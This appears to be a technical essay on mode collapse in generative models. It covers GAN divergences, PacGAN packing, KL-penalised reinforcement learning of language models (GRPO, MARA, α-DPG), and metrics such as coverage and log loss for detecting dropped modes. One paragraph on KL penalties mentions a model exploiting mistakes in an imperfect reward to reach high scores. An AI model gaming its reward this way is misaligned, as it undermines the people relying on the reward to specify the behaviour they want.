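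*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) goes further and argues that GAN training doesn't work by steadily reducing any divergence. In one of its tests, a GAN had a large gradient between two well-separated bell curves, where Jensen-Shannon has almost none. Shannon and colleagues reply that the test used the −log D loss, so the gradient should be compared with that of the softened reverse KL, which is also large there. In a small experiment, they fitted one bell curve to two clusters, and training ended near the minimum of the divergence their theory predicts. They also examined StyleGAN, a large generator of faces trained with −log D and an added penalty. Its discriminator could easily recognise most generated faces as fake, but its outputs showed no sign of substantial mode-seeking. A mode-seeking divergence therefore doesn't always lead to a serious loss of modes.

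### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly compared divergences in distillation, which trains a one-step generator to match a diffusion model that needs many steps to produce an image. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) uses a discriminator to estimate p/q and trains the generator on a chosen divergence. On CIFAR-10, the FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) was 4.07 for reverse KL, 3.98 for Jensen-Shannon, 3.81 for squared Hellinger and 3.76 for forward KL. This is the order one would expect if covering more modes helped.

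The ranking reversed on a much larger image collection, where forward KL had an FID of 8.70 and Jensen-Shannon 7.45. The forward KL loss also fluctuated far more during training. The researchers suspect that the discriminator's estimates of p/q were inaccurate. Errors in a large ratio matter more under forward KL, because its gradient gives more weight to samples with a high p/q.

*Uni-Instruct* (2025) also reports a lower FID for forward KL and for Jeffrey's divergence, but finds training on Jensen-Shannon unstable. Both studies show that mode-covering divergences can help, but they differ on which ones are stable. FID measures image quality and variety together, so neither result shows how many modes a divergence preserved.

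Other researchers have changed the adversarial game instead of the divergence. The relativistic loss uses the difference between the discriminator's outputs for a real sample and a generated one. According to *GAS* (2025), this loss is meant to discourage mode dropping. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) adds a penalty to it and proves that training then converges if it starts close enough to a solution.

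Modes can also disappear without a discriminator. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) studies continuous normalising flows, which gradually transform one distribution into another. At one intermediate point in training, a small change to the weights led to a flow that either kept its modes or collapsed, depending on the direction of the change.

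### Showing the discriminator several samples

A repetitive generator is hard for a discriminator to detect from one sample at a time, since each image may look fine by itself. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces packing, which gives the discriminator several samples at once, either all real or all generated.

Their example shows how packing changes TV. In it, p is uniform between 0 and 1. One model omits the lowest fifth of the interval and has a density of 1.25 on the rest. The other has a density of 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both have a TV of 0.2 from p. Forward KL distinguishes them even without packing, since it is infinite for the first model and 0.087 nats for the second.

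If the discriminator instead receives pairs of independent samples, a real pair contains no sample from the omitted fifth with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The first model's pairs never contain one, so the overlap between the distributions of real and generated pairs is 0.64 and the TV is 0.36.

For the second model, the pairs fall into four equal squares, depending on which half each sample comes from. Real pairs have a density of 1 in every square, while generated pairs have densities of 0.36, 0.84, 0.84 and 1.96. Averaging the smaller of the two densities in each square gives an overlap of (0.36 + 0.84 + 0.84 + 1)/4, or 0.76, so TV is only 0.24.

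| Samples judged together | TV, model that omits a fifth | TV, uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

Lin and colleagues prove that when two distributions have a TV of τ, the TV between groups of m samples is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m. The model that omits a fifth reaches this limit at every group size. So does a model that puts a fifth of its probability where p is zero, because TV is symmetric. Packing therefore increases the TV penalty for both extreme errors, not specifically for dropped modes. It would not change how forward KL ranks models, because KL adds up over independent samples, so judging pairs doubles it for every model.

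The paper's experiments count how many modes appear in a few thousand generated samples or more. Two tests use clusters of points in a plane. The others use images of three handwritten digits stacked together, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. These are average counts:

| Test | Modes in the data | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of clusters | 8 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
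| Grid of clusters | 25 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Stacked digits, DCGAN | 1,000 | 78.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stacked digits, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 1,000 | 78.5 | 484.5 | 601.3 | 667.4 |
| Stacked digits, discriminator half the generator's size | 1,000 | 487.7 | 840.7 | 866.6 | 820.2 |
| Stacked digits, Wasserstein GAN | 1,000 | 314.3 | 927.6 | 948.7 | 965.7 |

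Packing samples in pairs gives most of the gain. Packing adds very few parameters to the discriminator, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the theory covers only TV, and none of these networks was trained with it. The DCGAN used the usual −log D loss.

Without packing, the Wasserstein GAN missed more than two thirds of the modes, even though Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that it makes mode collapse impossible. Their argument assumes that the discriminator is trained to its optimum before each generator step. Lin and colleagues based this test on their DCGAN set-up, which makes two generator updates for every discriminator update, so the result shows how the method behaves when that assumption fails.

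Replacing the smallest discriminator with one twice its size raised the mode count from 78.5 to 487.7 with no change to the loss, although size made little difference on the grid of clusters. Lin and colleagues also quote earlier results for unrolled GANs, in which each generator update accounts for how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps. With the smallest discriminator, looking ahead ten steps raised the count from 30.6 to 327.2. Neither change alters the divergence that an ideal discriminator would measure, so the divergence can't be the whole explanation for missing modes. In these tests, it seems to matter less than how well the discriminator keeps up with the generator.

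## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Like a GAN's generator, a language model in reinforcement learning improves by producing samples and receiving a score for each one. This score, called a reward, may come from a program that checks maths answers or from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a text. Models trained this way usually get more answers right on the first attempt, but given many attempts they often solve fewer problems than before. Researchers disagree about whether the divergence causes this decline.

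### The target inside the objective

A model could maximise its average reward by repeating the single best-scoring answer. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the model made before this training began. The model q is trained to maximise

Σ q(x) R(x) − β KL(q‖p_ref)

where R(x) is the reward for answer x, p_ref is the reference model's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they fit into one sum:

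−β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / (p_ref(x) e^(R(x)/β)) )

The expression under q(x) doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p(x) = p_ref(x) e^(R(x)/β) / Z

The objective is then β log Z − β KL(q‖p). Since Z doesn't depend on the model, the optimum is q = p, and any increase in the objective is a decrease in reverse KL from the model to p. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this optimum as the reference distribution tilted exponentially by the reward.

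Suppose 45% of the reference model's answers to a problem are correct and use algebra, 5% are correct and use a diagram, and 50% are wrong. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0.

| | Correct, algebra | Correct, diagram | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Target at β = 1 | 65.8% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.005% |

KL is therefore both the penalty for leaving the reference model and the divergence to the target p that training minimises. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* points out that training minimises this divergence only when the penalty is switched on, and some training on checkable problems switches it off by setting β to zero.

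### Why reverse KL gets the blame

According to the common account, reverse KL tolerates dropped modes, so a model trained on it loses diversity. Li and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim in *TMPO*, writing that the model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty".

That is an overstatement, since dropping diagrams from a target that is 10% diagrams gives a KL divergence of 0.105 nats. The objective multiplies this by β, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is about 0.001 units of reward. A model that couldn't do both methods well would score higher on the objective by abandoning diagrams if that raised its accuracy by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

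A model that can match the target has no such reason to drop modes. If it still drops them, the explanation must lie in how training proceeds. For example, reverse KL gives a weak gradient to a mode that the model has nearly lost.

### Changing the divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested whether other divergences preserve more solutions. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the initial model. They put the prompts it nearly always solved (at least six correct answers for Llama models, seven for Qwen) in one set and the harder prompts in another.

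On the harder prompts, the model trained on reward alone. On the easy ones, it trained only to minimise its divergence from the initial model, measured by either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon. The researchers estimated forward KL from correct answers stored before training, which makes it equivalent to log loss on the model's own earlier answers. They call this a rehearsal mechanism.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird dataset. They then tested it on Bird, on another query dataset called Spider, and on six sets of maths problems with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and its variant DAPO had no divergence term. These are the percentages solved:

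| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

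Forward and reverse KL did equally well with 16 attempts on Bird, the dataset the models were trained on. Forward KL did better on Spider and in maths, so it mainly protected skills that the reward didn't cover. Reverse KL can't be the only cause of the losses, because GRPO without it did just as badly on Spider.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths instead, average coverage over several attempts rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen-Shannon. The same kind of training lowered Llama's coverage from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with forward KL.

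The design makes it hard to separate the effect of the divergence from that of the rehearsal. Some evidence points to the divergence, since among α-divergences the share of Spider problems solved in 16 attempts rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as the setting moved towards forward KL. But the amount of rehearsal mattered at least as much. With Jensen-Shannon throughout, changing which prompts counted as easy moved the Spider result between 84.1% and 90.3%, a wider range than the gap between reverse and forward KL. The highest figure came from using every prompt for both purposes, which also reduced single-attempt accuracy on Bird to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

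Other comparisons of the two directions conflict. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better maths results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), forward KL made learning steadier but lowered the final reward. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but measured it against an adjusted copy of the current model, which there is good reason not to match exactly. These studies compared performance, so they provide little evidence about which direction keeps more modes.

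### When the target is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object that the common account looks in the wrong place. A model as flexible as a language model can come close to its target under either direction of KL, they argue, so the important question is whether the target itself is diverse. Z cancels when one compares two answers, which gives a simple formula for their ratio under the target:

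p(x)/p(y) = p_ref(x)/p_ref(y) × e^((R(x) − R(y))/β)

If both answers are correct and earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of algebra to diagrams stays at the reference model's 9 to 1 for every value of β. In the example above, the diagram method rises from 5% to 10% as the wrong answers disappear, but algebra rises by the same factor. If the reference model's ratio were 10,000 to 1, the target's would be too, and weakening the penalty wouldn't change it.

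If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β greatly magnifies the difference. Suppose the grader gives algebra 1 and diagrams 0.9. At β = 0.01, this gap multiplies the ratio of algebra to diagrams by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 9 to 1 becomes about 198,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues use the example of β = 0.001, a common value, at which the same gap multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. A perfectly trained model would then, in practice, never draw a diagram.

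The narrowing can also favour the rarer method. If the reward for diagrams is 0.1 higher than for algebra, the target at β = 0.01 makes diagrams about 2,400 times as likely as algebra. The two methods are equally likely only at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a small artificial problem with two good regions. The formula predicted that the more likely region would change at a β of about 0.13, and in their experiment it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

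*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the target gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does. But that probability can be one in 198,000 or one in 10⁴⁴, and no realistic number of samples would be expected to include an answer with the second probability.

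### A forward KL penalty

Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target. The objective becomes

Σ q(x) R(x) − β KL(p_ref‖q)

The part of the penalty that depends on the model is β Σ p_ref(x) log q(x). To find the maximum while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, subtract λ(Σ q(x) − 1) and set the slope for each q(x) to zero:

R(x) + β p_ref(x)/q(x) − λ = 0

This gives

q(x) = β p_ref(x)/(λ − R(x))

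where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optima for both penalties.

Answers with equal rewards again keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. When rewards differ, λ approaches the highest reward as β shrinks, so the best answer's denominator approaches zero and its probability approaches 1. The table shows the probability of using diagrams when they get a reward of 0.9, algebra gets 1, and the reference model uses diagrams 10% of the time.

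| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 0.92% |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ % | 0.10% |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee a diverse target, but the reverse penalty's target is much narrower when β is small. As β shrinks, the share of answers with a diagram falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially in 1/β under the reverse one. At β = 0.01, the model would still draw a diagram about once in 109 answers under the forward penalty, which is often enough for best-of-N sampling to find one.

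They also prove that, for general rewards, this objective doesn't minimise forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising forward KL to the exponentially tilted target would require drawing samples from that target and training on them with log loss. Fine-tuning only on high-reward answers approximates this.

The objection applies less directly to *The Choice of Divergence*. In that paper, the model trained on the easy prompts with forward KL and no reward, so the target was the initial model and the usual reasoning about coverage holds.

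### Raising the reward of rarer answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the target by adjusting the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks an anchor z from the answers that score above some threshold, choosing the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every other answer x above the threshold then gets the reward

R(z) + β(log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(x))

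Under a reverse KL penalty, the extra term cancels the reference model's preference among good answers, so the target distribution gives them all equal probability. For the diagram method at β = 0.01, this term is 0.01 × log 9, or only about 0.022.

In text, the formula equalises individual answers, so a method that can be worded in more ways still gets more probability in total.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Without MARA, all but one of the training runs collapsed to a single answer. With it, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the initial model produced more often. But something besides the target seems to have contributed to the collapse, because a target that keeps the initial ratio can't explain a run that settled on 2, and it explains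 complete collapse onto 1 only if the initial model hardly ever chose 2.

On open-ended questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and measured diversity by the number of distinct kinds of answer.

| Training | Reward from a separate model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
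| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version is clearly different from the others. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning didn't improve over GRPO.

In drug discovery, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same. The method works with either penalty, but its gains outside the two-number test are modest.

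### Comparing divergences on a fixed target

Isolating the effect of the divergence requires a fixed target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used one in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, with an algorithm called f-DPG. The model samples an answer, and the algorithm scores it according to p/q, the answer's probability under the target divided by its probability under the model. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average scores.

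The table shows these scores without constants that don't affect the average gradient. The target uses diagrams 10% of the time and the model 0.1%. The last column is for an answer that the model gives a million times as often as the target does.

| Divergence | Score | Diagram, p/q = 100 | Algebra, p/q = 0.9 | p/q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/q | 100 | 0.9 | 0.000001 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/q) | 4.6 | −0.1 | −13.8 |
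| Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + p/q) − log 2 | 3.9 | −0.05 | −0.7 |
| TV | ½ if p/q > 1, −½ if p/q < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL rewards a neglected answer very strongly, reverse KL punishes an unwanted one, and TV ignores the size of the error.

Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on targets such as positive sentiment, with β = 0.1. Training on reverse KL gave the highest reward, but it produced less varied texts and did not reduce forward KL, TV or Jensen-Shannon. Training on any of those three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

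Forward KL did worse than every other divergence when the target required a particular word, such as "Wikileaks", which the original model used in about 8 texts per million. This was true even when the researchers measured the result in forward KL. They suspect that rare, very large scores made the gradient too noisy. TV avoids such extreme scores but did poorly when the original model was already close to the target. Its scores then kept jumping between ½ and −½ even though only small corrections were needed.

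One of their checks is directly relevant to GX-Chen and colleagues' argument. When the model had the same architecture as the target and could match it, training on reverse KL initially made the output less varied, but the model later recovered and covered the rest of the target. Stopping the run early would have made the collapse look permanent.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extended the method to large reasoning models under the name α-DPG. Their target is the reference model with all wrong answers removed, the limit of the tilted target as β goes to zero. Exact reverse KL to this target is useless as a loss because, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers some probability, as ordinary language models do. α-DPG therefore uses divergences between forward KL, at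 α = 0, and reverse KL, at α = 1 (the opposite of Minka's numbering).

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and tested it on 200 others. With α = 0.25, the trained model proved more theorems in 256 attempts than any model trained with the competing methods. With α at 0.995 or above, its single-attempt accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The model trained using GRPO with no penalty had much higher single-attempt accuracy than the initial model, but the initial model proved more theorems when both had 16 attempts. On one theorem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

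Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. Their results support a role for the divergence, but the strength of the penalty also mattered. GRPO with a strong reverse KL penalty (β = 0.1) avoided most of the damage and made only three theorems unsolvable, the same number as α-DPG at α = 0.25. The low-α runs needed a cap on the scores to remain stable, so they didn't train on the exact divergence.

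Kruszewski and colleagues disagree with GX-Chen and colleagues partly about what counts as diverse. For equally rewarded answers, both groups describe the same target, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. Kruszewski and colleagues see this as preserving everything the reference model learned, while GX-Chen and colleagues want good answers to be equally likely. When rewards differ and β is small, the tilted target is narrow, and approximating it better would only make the model narrower.

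### Collapse on the way to the target

A model can also lose a mode before it gets anywhere near the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the average reward itself. They analyse a softmax model with one logit for each outcome and no penalty. An outcome's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. For outcomes i and j, with advantages a_i and a_j, the logarithm of their ratio therefore changes at the rate

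q_i a_i − q_j a_j

Two correct methods with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger q, so the model samples it more often and its lead grows.

These equations have an exact solution in the example with 45% algebra, 5% diagrams and 50% wrong answers. The ratio of algebra to diagrams starts at 9 to 1, then rises to about 25 to 1 when 90% of answers are correct and about 80 to 1 when 99% are. Every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the shift towards algebra comes entirely from the path training takes.

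The feedback weakens as accuracy rises, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. A KL penalty also counteracts the feedback, though only weakly when β is small. With any β above zero, the optimum keeps the 9 to 1 ratio, so collapse isn't inevitable in the long run. Real language models share parameters between answers, so their ratios needn't follow these equations. Still, the mechanism could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' two-number runs collapsed even though both answers earned the same reward.

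Sinha and colleagues' correction divides each reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. If nine answers use algebra and one uses a diagram, the diagram's reward is multiplied by 10 and each algebra reward by 1.11, so the two methods get equal total weight. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's share in the stable result is proportional to its reward.

On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The distance from the desired distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, it fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The correction needs a rule for which answers count as the same outcome, and it can't help an outcome that never appears in the group.

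### Whether a model should keep its variety

Some alignment researchers dispute the assumption behind all of these remedies, that losing modes is a fault. They argue that a model choosing an action should choose the best one every time, because randomness only adds worse choices. If users want ten different ideas, the reward should account for that, for instance by being lower for an answer that repeats an earlier one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* follows this approach, combining a learned measure of diversity with the reward for quality.

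Other researchers want a model to stay close to its original distribution because rewards are imperfect. A model that moves far enough to reach the highest-scoring answer may find one that exploits a mistake in the reward. *SAGE* keeps the penalty for this reason but changes the reference distribution so that the penalty no longer favours the methods the model already uses most. For a model meant to predict what people would write, matching the distribution is itself the goal.

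Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their more diverse models follow the checker's feedback less strictly. This does little harm in theorem proving, because the checker can reject a faulty proof, but they warn that it could matter more when the reward represents a rule about how a model should behave.

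## Checking a trained model for dropped modes

A model that has dropped a mode can still earn a high reward, and all of its samples can look fine. *Spurious samples in deep generative models* (2018) shows that a missing mode is hard to spot by eye even in handwritten digits. Viewers need a sample of the rarer handwriting for comparison before they notice the gap.

If someone suspects that a model has dropped a particular mode, they can count how often it appears in the model's samples. Suppose 10% of the solutions in the data use a diagram, but none of 3,000 solutions sampled from the model does. One can then be 95% confident that the model draws a diagram less than once in 1,000 answers. The count can't show whether the model draws a diagram once in 100,000 answers or never. Finding a dropped mode that nobody suspects takes a broader search.

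### Held-out log loss

The broad check that takes the least compute is the log loss on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training. It requires no samples from the model, and it shows how rare a mode has become. If a model makes a mode a thousand times too rare, the log loss on each example from that mode is 6.9 nats higher than it should be.

A small dropped mode is hard to detect from the average loss. Dropping a mode of weight 0.001 adds only 0.001 × 6.9, or about 0.007 nats, to the average, and making everything else slightly more likely subtracts about 0.001 nats. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 nat, their average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01 nats, which is larger than the whole effect.

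The worst-scored examples are therefore worth reading. About ten of the 10,000 come from the lost mode, and sorting by loss should put them near the top. Typing errors, corrupted files and very long texts will be there too. A second model helps to separate them, because a merely unpredictable example has a high loss under both models, while an example from the lost mode has a high loss only under the model that dropped it. Chen and colleagues' pairwise comparison of checkpoints relies on the same idea.

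If the examples are labelled, for instance by language or solution method, one can also average the loss within each group. Ten examples from a group are then enough to reveal a gap of 6.9 nats, provided an earlier checkpoint or another model gives a normal loss for that group to compare against.

A mode of weight 0.001 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 held-out examples. But if the people who collected the data missed a mode entirely, neither the training set nor the held-out set will contain it, so the log loss can't reveal it.

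GANs don't assign probabilities to examples, so *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) uses a discriminator instead. If the discriminator gives a held-out example a probability near 1 of being real, the model probably produces nothing like it, and the share of such examples estimates the total weight of the missing modes. This works only if the discriminator relies on the content of the images. A discriminator that Arjovsky and Bottou trained from scratch reached 100% accuracy against a DCGAN, so a similar one might give every real image a probability near 1, and the test would then count every mode as missing.

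### Precision, recall and coverage

Comparing samples with data works for any model that can produce samples. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues that a single score isn't enough for this comparison. Two generators of handwritten digits had similar FIDs, 32 and 29, but their samples looked very different, and one produced poor-quality images but seemed to cover all ten digits. The paper separates precision, the quality of the model's samples, from recall, the proportion of the data that the model covers.

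Later work mostly builds on the version in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019). A pretrained classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, so that similar images are close together. A sphere is drawn around each real image, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside any of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

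In a small example on a line, with k = 1, the real points are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one mode and 10 and 11 in another. The model has dropped the second mode and produces 0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 2.2, 2.8 and a bad sample at 7, which belongs to neither mode.

Every real point's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so the real spheres cover −1 to 4 and 9 to 12. Five of the six generated points fall inside them, so precision is 0.83. The first five generated points have spheres of radius 0.6, which cover only the first mode. But the garbage point's nearest neighbour is 4.2 away, so its sphere runs from 2.8 to 11.2 and covers the whole second mode. Recall is therefore 1, whereas without the garbage point it would be 0.67.

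*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by using only the spheres around real points. Its measure, coverage, is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated point. In the example, coverage is 4 out of 6, or 0.67, with or without the garbage.

The difference also matters on realistic data. Naeem and colleagues took a mixture of ten modes and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Recall barely changed until that mode held 90% of the samples, while coverage fell steadily. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) reports that, on brain scans, removing generated images even raised recall, because the remaining ones were farther apart and had larger spheres.

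Coverage has a known value for a perfect model. With equal numbers of real and generated points, a real point's sphere is empty only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. Each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so this happens with probability 1/2^k. At k = 5 a perfect model therefore scores about 0.97. The same argument shows what happens in a region where the model produces only a fraction r of the correct share. Each neighbour is then real with probability 1/(1 + r), and coverage there is

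1 − 1/(1 + r)^k

| Fraction of the correct share | Coverage of the region at k = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0 | 0% |

Coverage is thus good at detecting modes that have almost vanished, but it barely changes when the model halves a mode's weight. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. A mode also needs at least k + 1 real examples, or its spheres will reach into neighbouring modes and generated samples there will count towards its coverage. For a mode of weight 0.001, that means at least 6,000 real images and preferably several times more.

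### Counting how many samples are nearby

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) made coverage more sensitive to partial losses in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Clipped Coverage counts the generated points in the sphere around each real point, up to a maximum of k, instead of checking for at least one. A correction then makes the score fall linearly as unrealistic samples replace good ones, so a set with 20% noise would score 0.8. Clipped Density measures realism in a similar way.

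To test the measures on a rare mode, the researchers used eight classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20,000 images each for the real and synthetic sets. They added up to 2,500 truck images to the real set only. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew, while Clipped Density stayed flat, as it should when every synthetic image is still realistic. The paper reports a response when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set. That would be a quarter of one image, so it presumably means a fraction of 0.00125, or about 25 trucks.

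Detecting 25 trucks would be harder in ordinary use, because losing a mode of weight 0.001 lowers the score by only about 0.001. In another of the paper's tests, the score's standard deviation across random subsets was as high as 0.008, even with 50,000 images on each side of the comparison.

*CADMA* (2026) pairs real points with generated points inside their spheres, using each generated point at most once. Its coverage score is the largest share of real points that can be paired this way, so one generated point can no longer cover a whole neighbourhood of real points.

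The main test used a mixture of seven equal Gaussian modes and gradually moved the generated samples from six of them into the seventh. The correct score is the overlap between the two sets of mode weights, or 1 − TV, and it falls from 1 to 1/7. When half of the samples in the six modes have moved, the correct score is 0.57, but ordinary coverage is about 0.89 by the formula above. The researchers repeated the test with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table gives the average distance from the correct score.

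| Measure | Seven-mode mixture | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CADMA's coverage | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.239 |
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.252 |

The top two measures are close, so most of the improvement comes from counting nearby samples at all. When outliers replaced samples from the mixture, Clipped Coverage was slightly more accurate than CADMA (0.020 against 0.023).

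CADMA also reports a "mode dropping" score, which is easy to misread. It counts only real points that have some generated points nearby, so it falls again once a mode has disappeared completely. The list of uncovered real images is more useful. For StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the list included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters.

These scores approximate 1 − TV, so they are almost the same whether a mode has become extremely rare or has disappeared, but log loss can differ between the two cases.

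### When the features hide the mode

All of these measures depend on features that separate the modes. Nishankar and colleagues tried to distinguish real brain scans from generated ones by their features. Features from an encoder trained on medical images scored 0.819, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while those from the standard encoder for photographs scored 0.555. If a measure's features barely separate real scans from generated ones, it probably won't show that a model has dropped a rare kind of tumour.

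In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple checks on measures of realism and diversity, and every measure failed many of them. In one check, the real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and are identical in many others. When Salvy and colleagues reran the checks with their own measures included, none of the seven diversity measures passed this check. Such measures could also fail to detect the loss of a mode that differs from the others in a single respect.

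With a limited number of samples, single-number distances can also miss a lost mode if the loss doesn't shift the average of the features. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) tested kernel distances, which are common alternatives to FID, on pairs of sets with 780 samples each. They removed half of the largest of ten clusters from one set. The default distances detected the loss, but only because it had shifted the average of the features. After the researchers cancelled that shift on music and audio data, the defaults detected the loss in at most 8% of runs, when false alarms alone would account for about 5%. They recommend reporting such a distance with the number of samples and the changes it can detect at that number.

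### Counting repeats

A model with few distinct outputs soon repeats itself. A sample of s outputs contains about s²/2 pairs. If the model has K equally likely outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/K, so the expected number of matching pairs is about

s²/(2K)

This is the birthday problem. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, which gives 0.69 expected matches over 365 days and a 50% chance of at least one shared birthday. If outputs aren't equally likely, the probability that two of them match, which the collision ratio is based on, replaces 1/K.

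*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) applied this to image generators. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers checked them by eye for near-duplicates. For a DCGAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. The formula then gives about 115,000 distinct faces (Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate of 400², or 160,000). A different type of GAN needed batches of 1,000, which implies about 720,000. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches of 50 car images were enough, which is equivalent to about 1,800 distinct cars.

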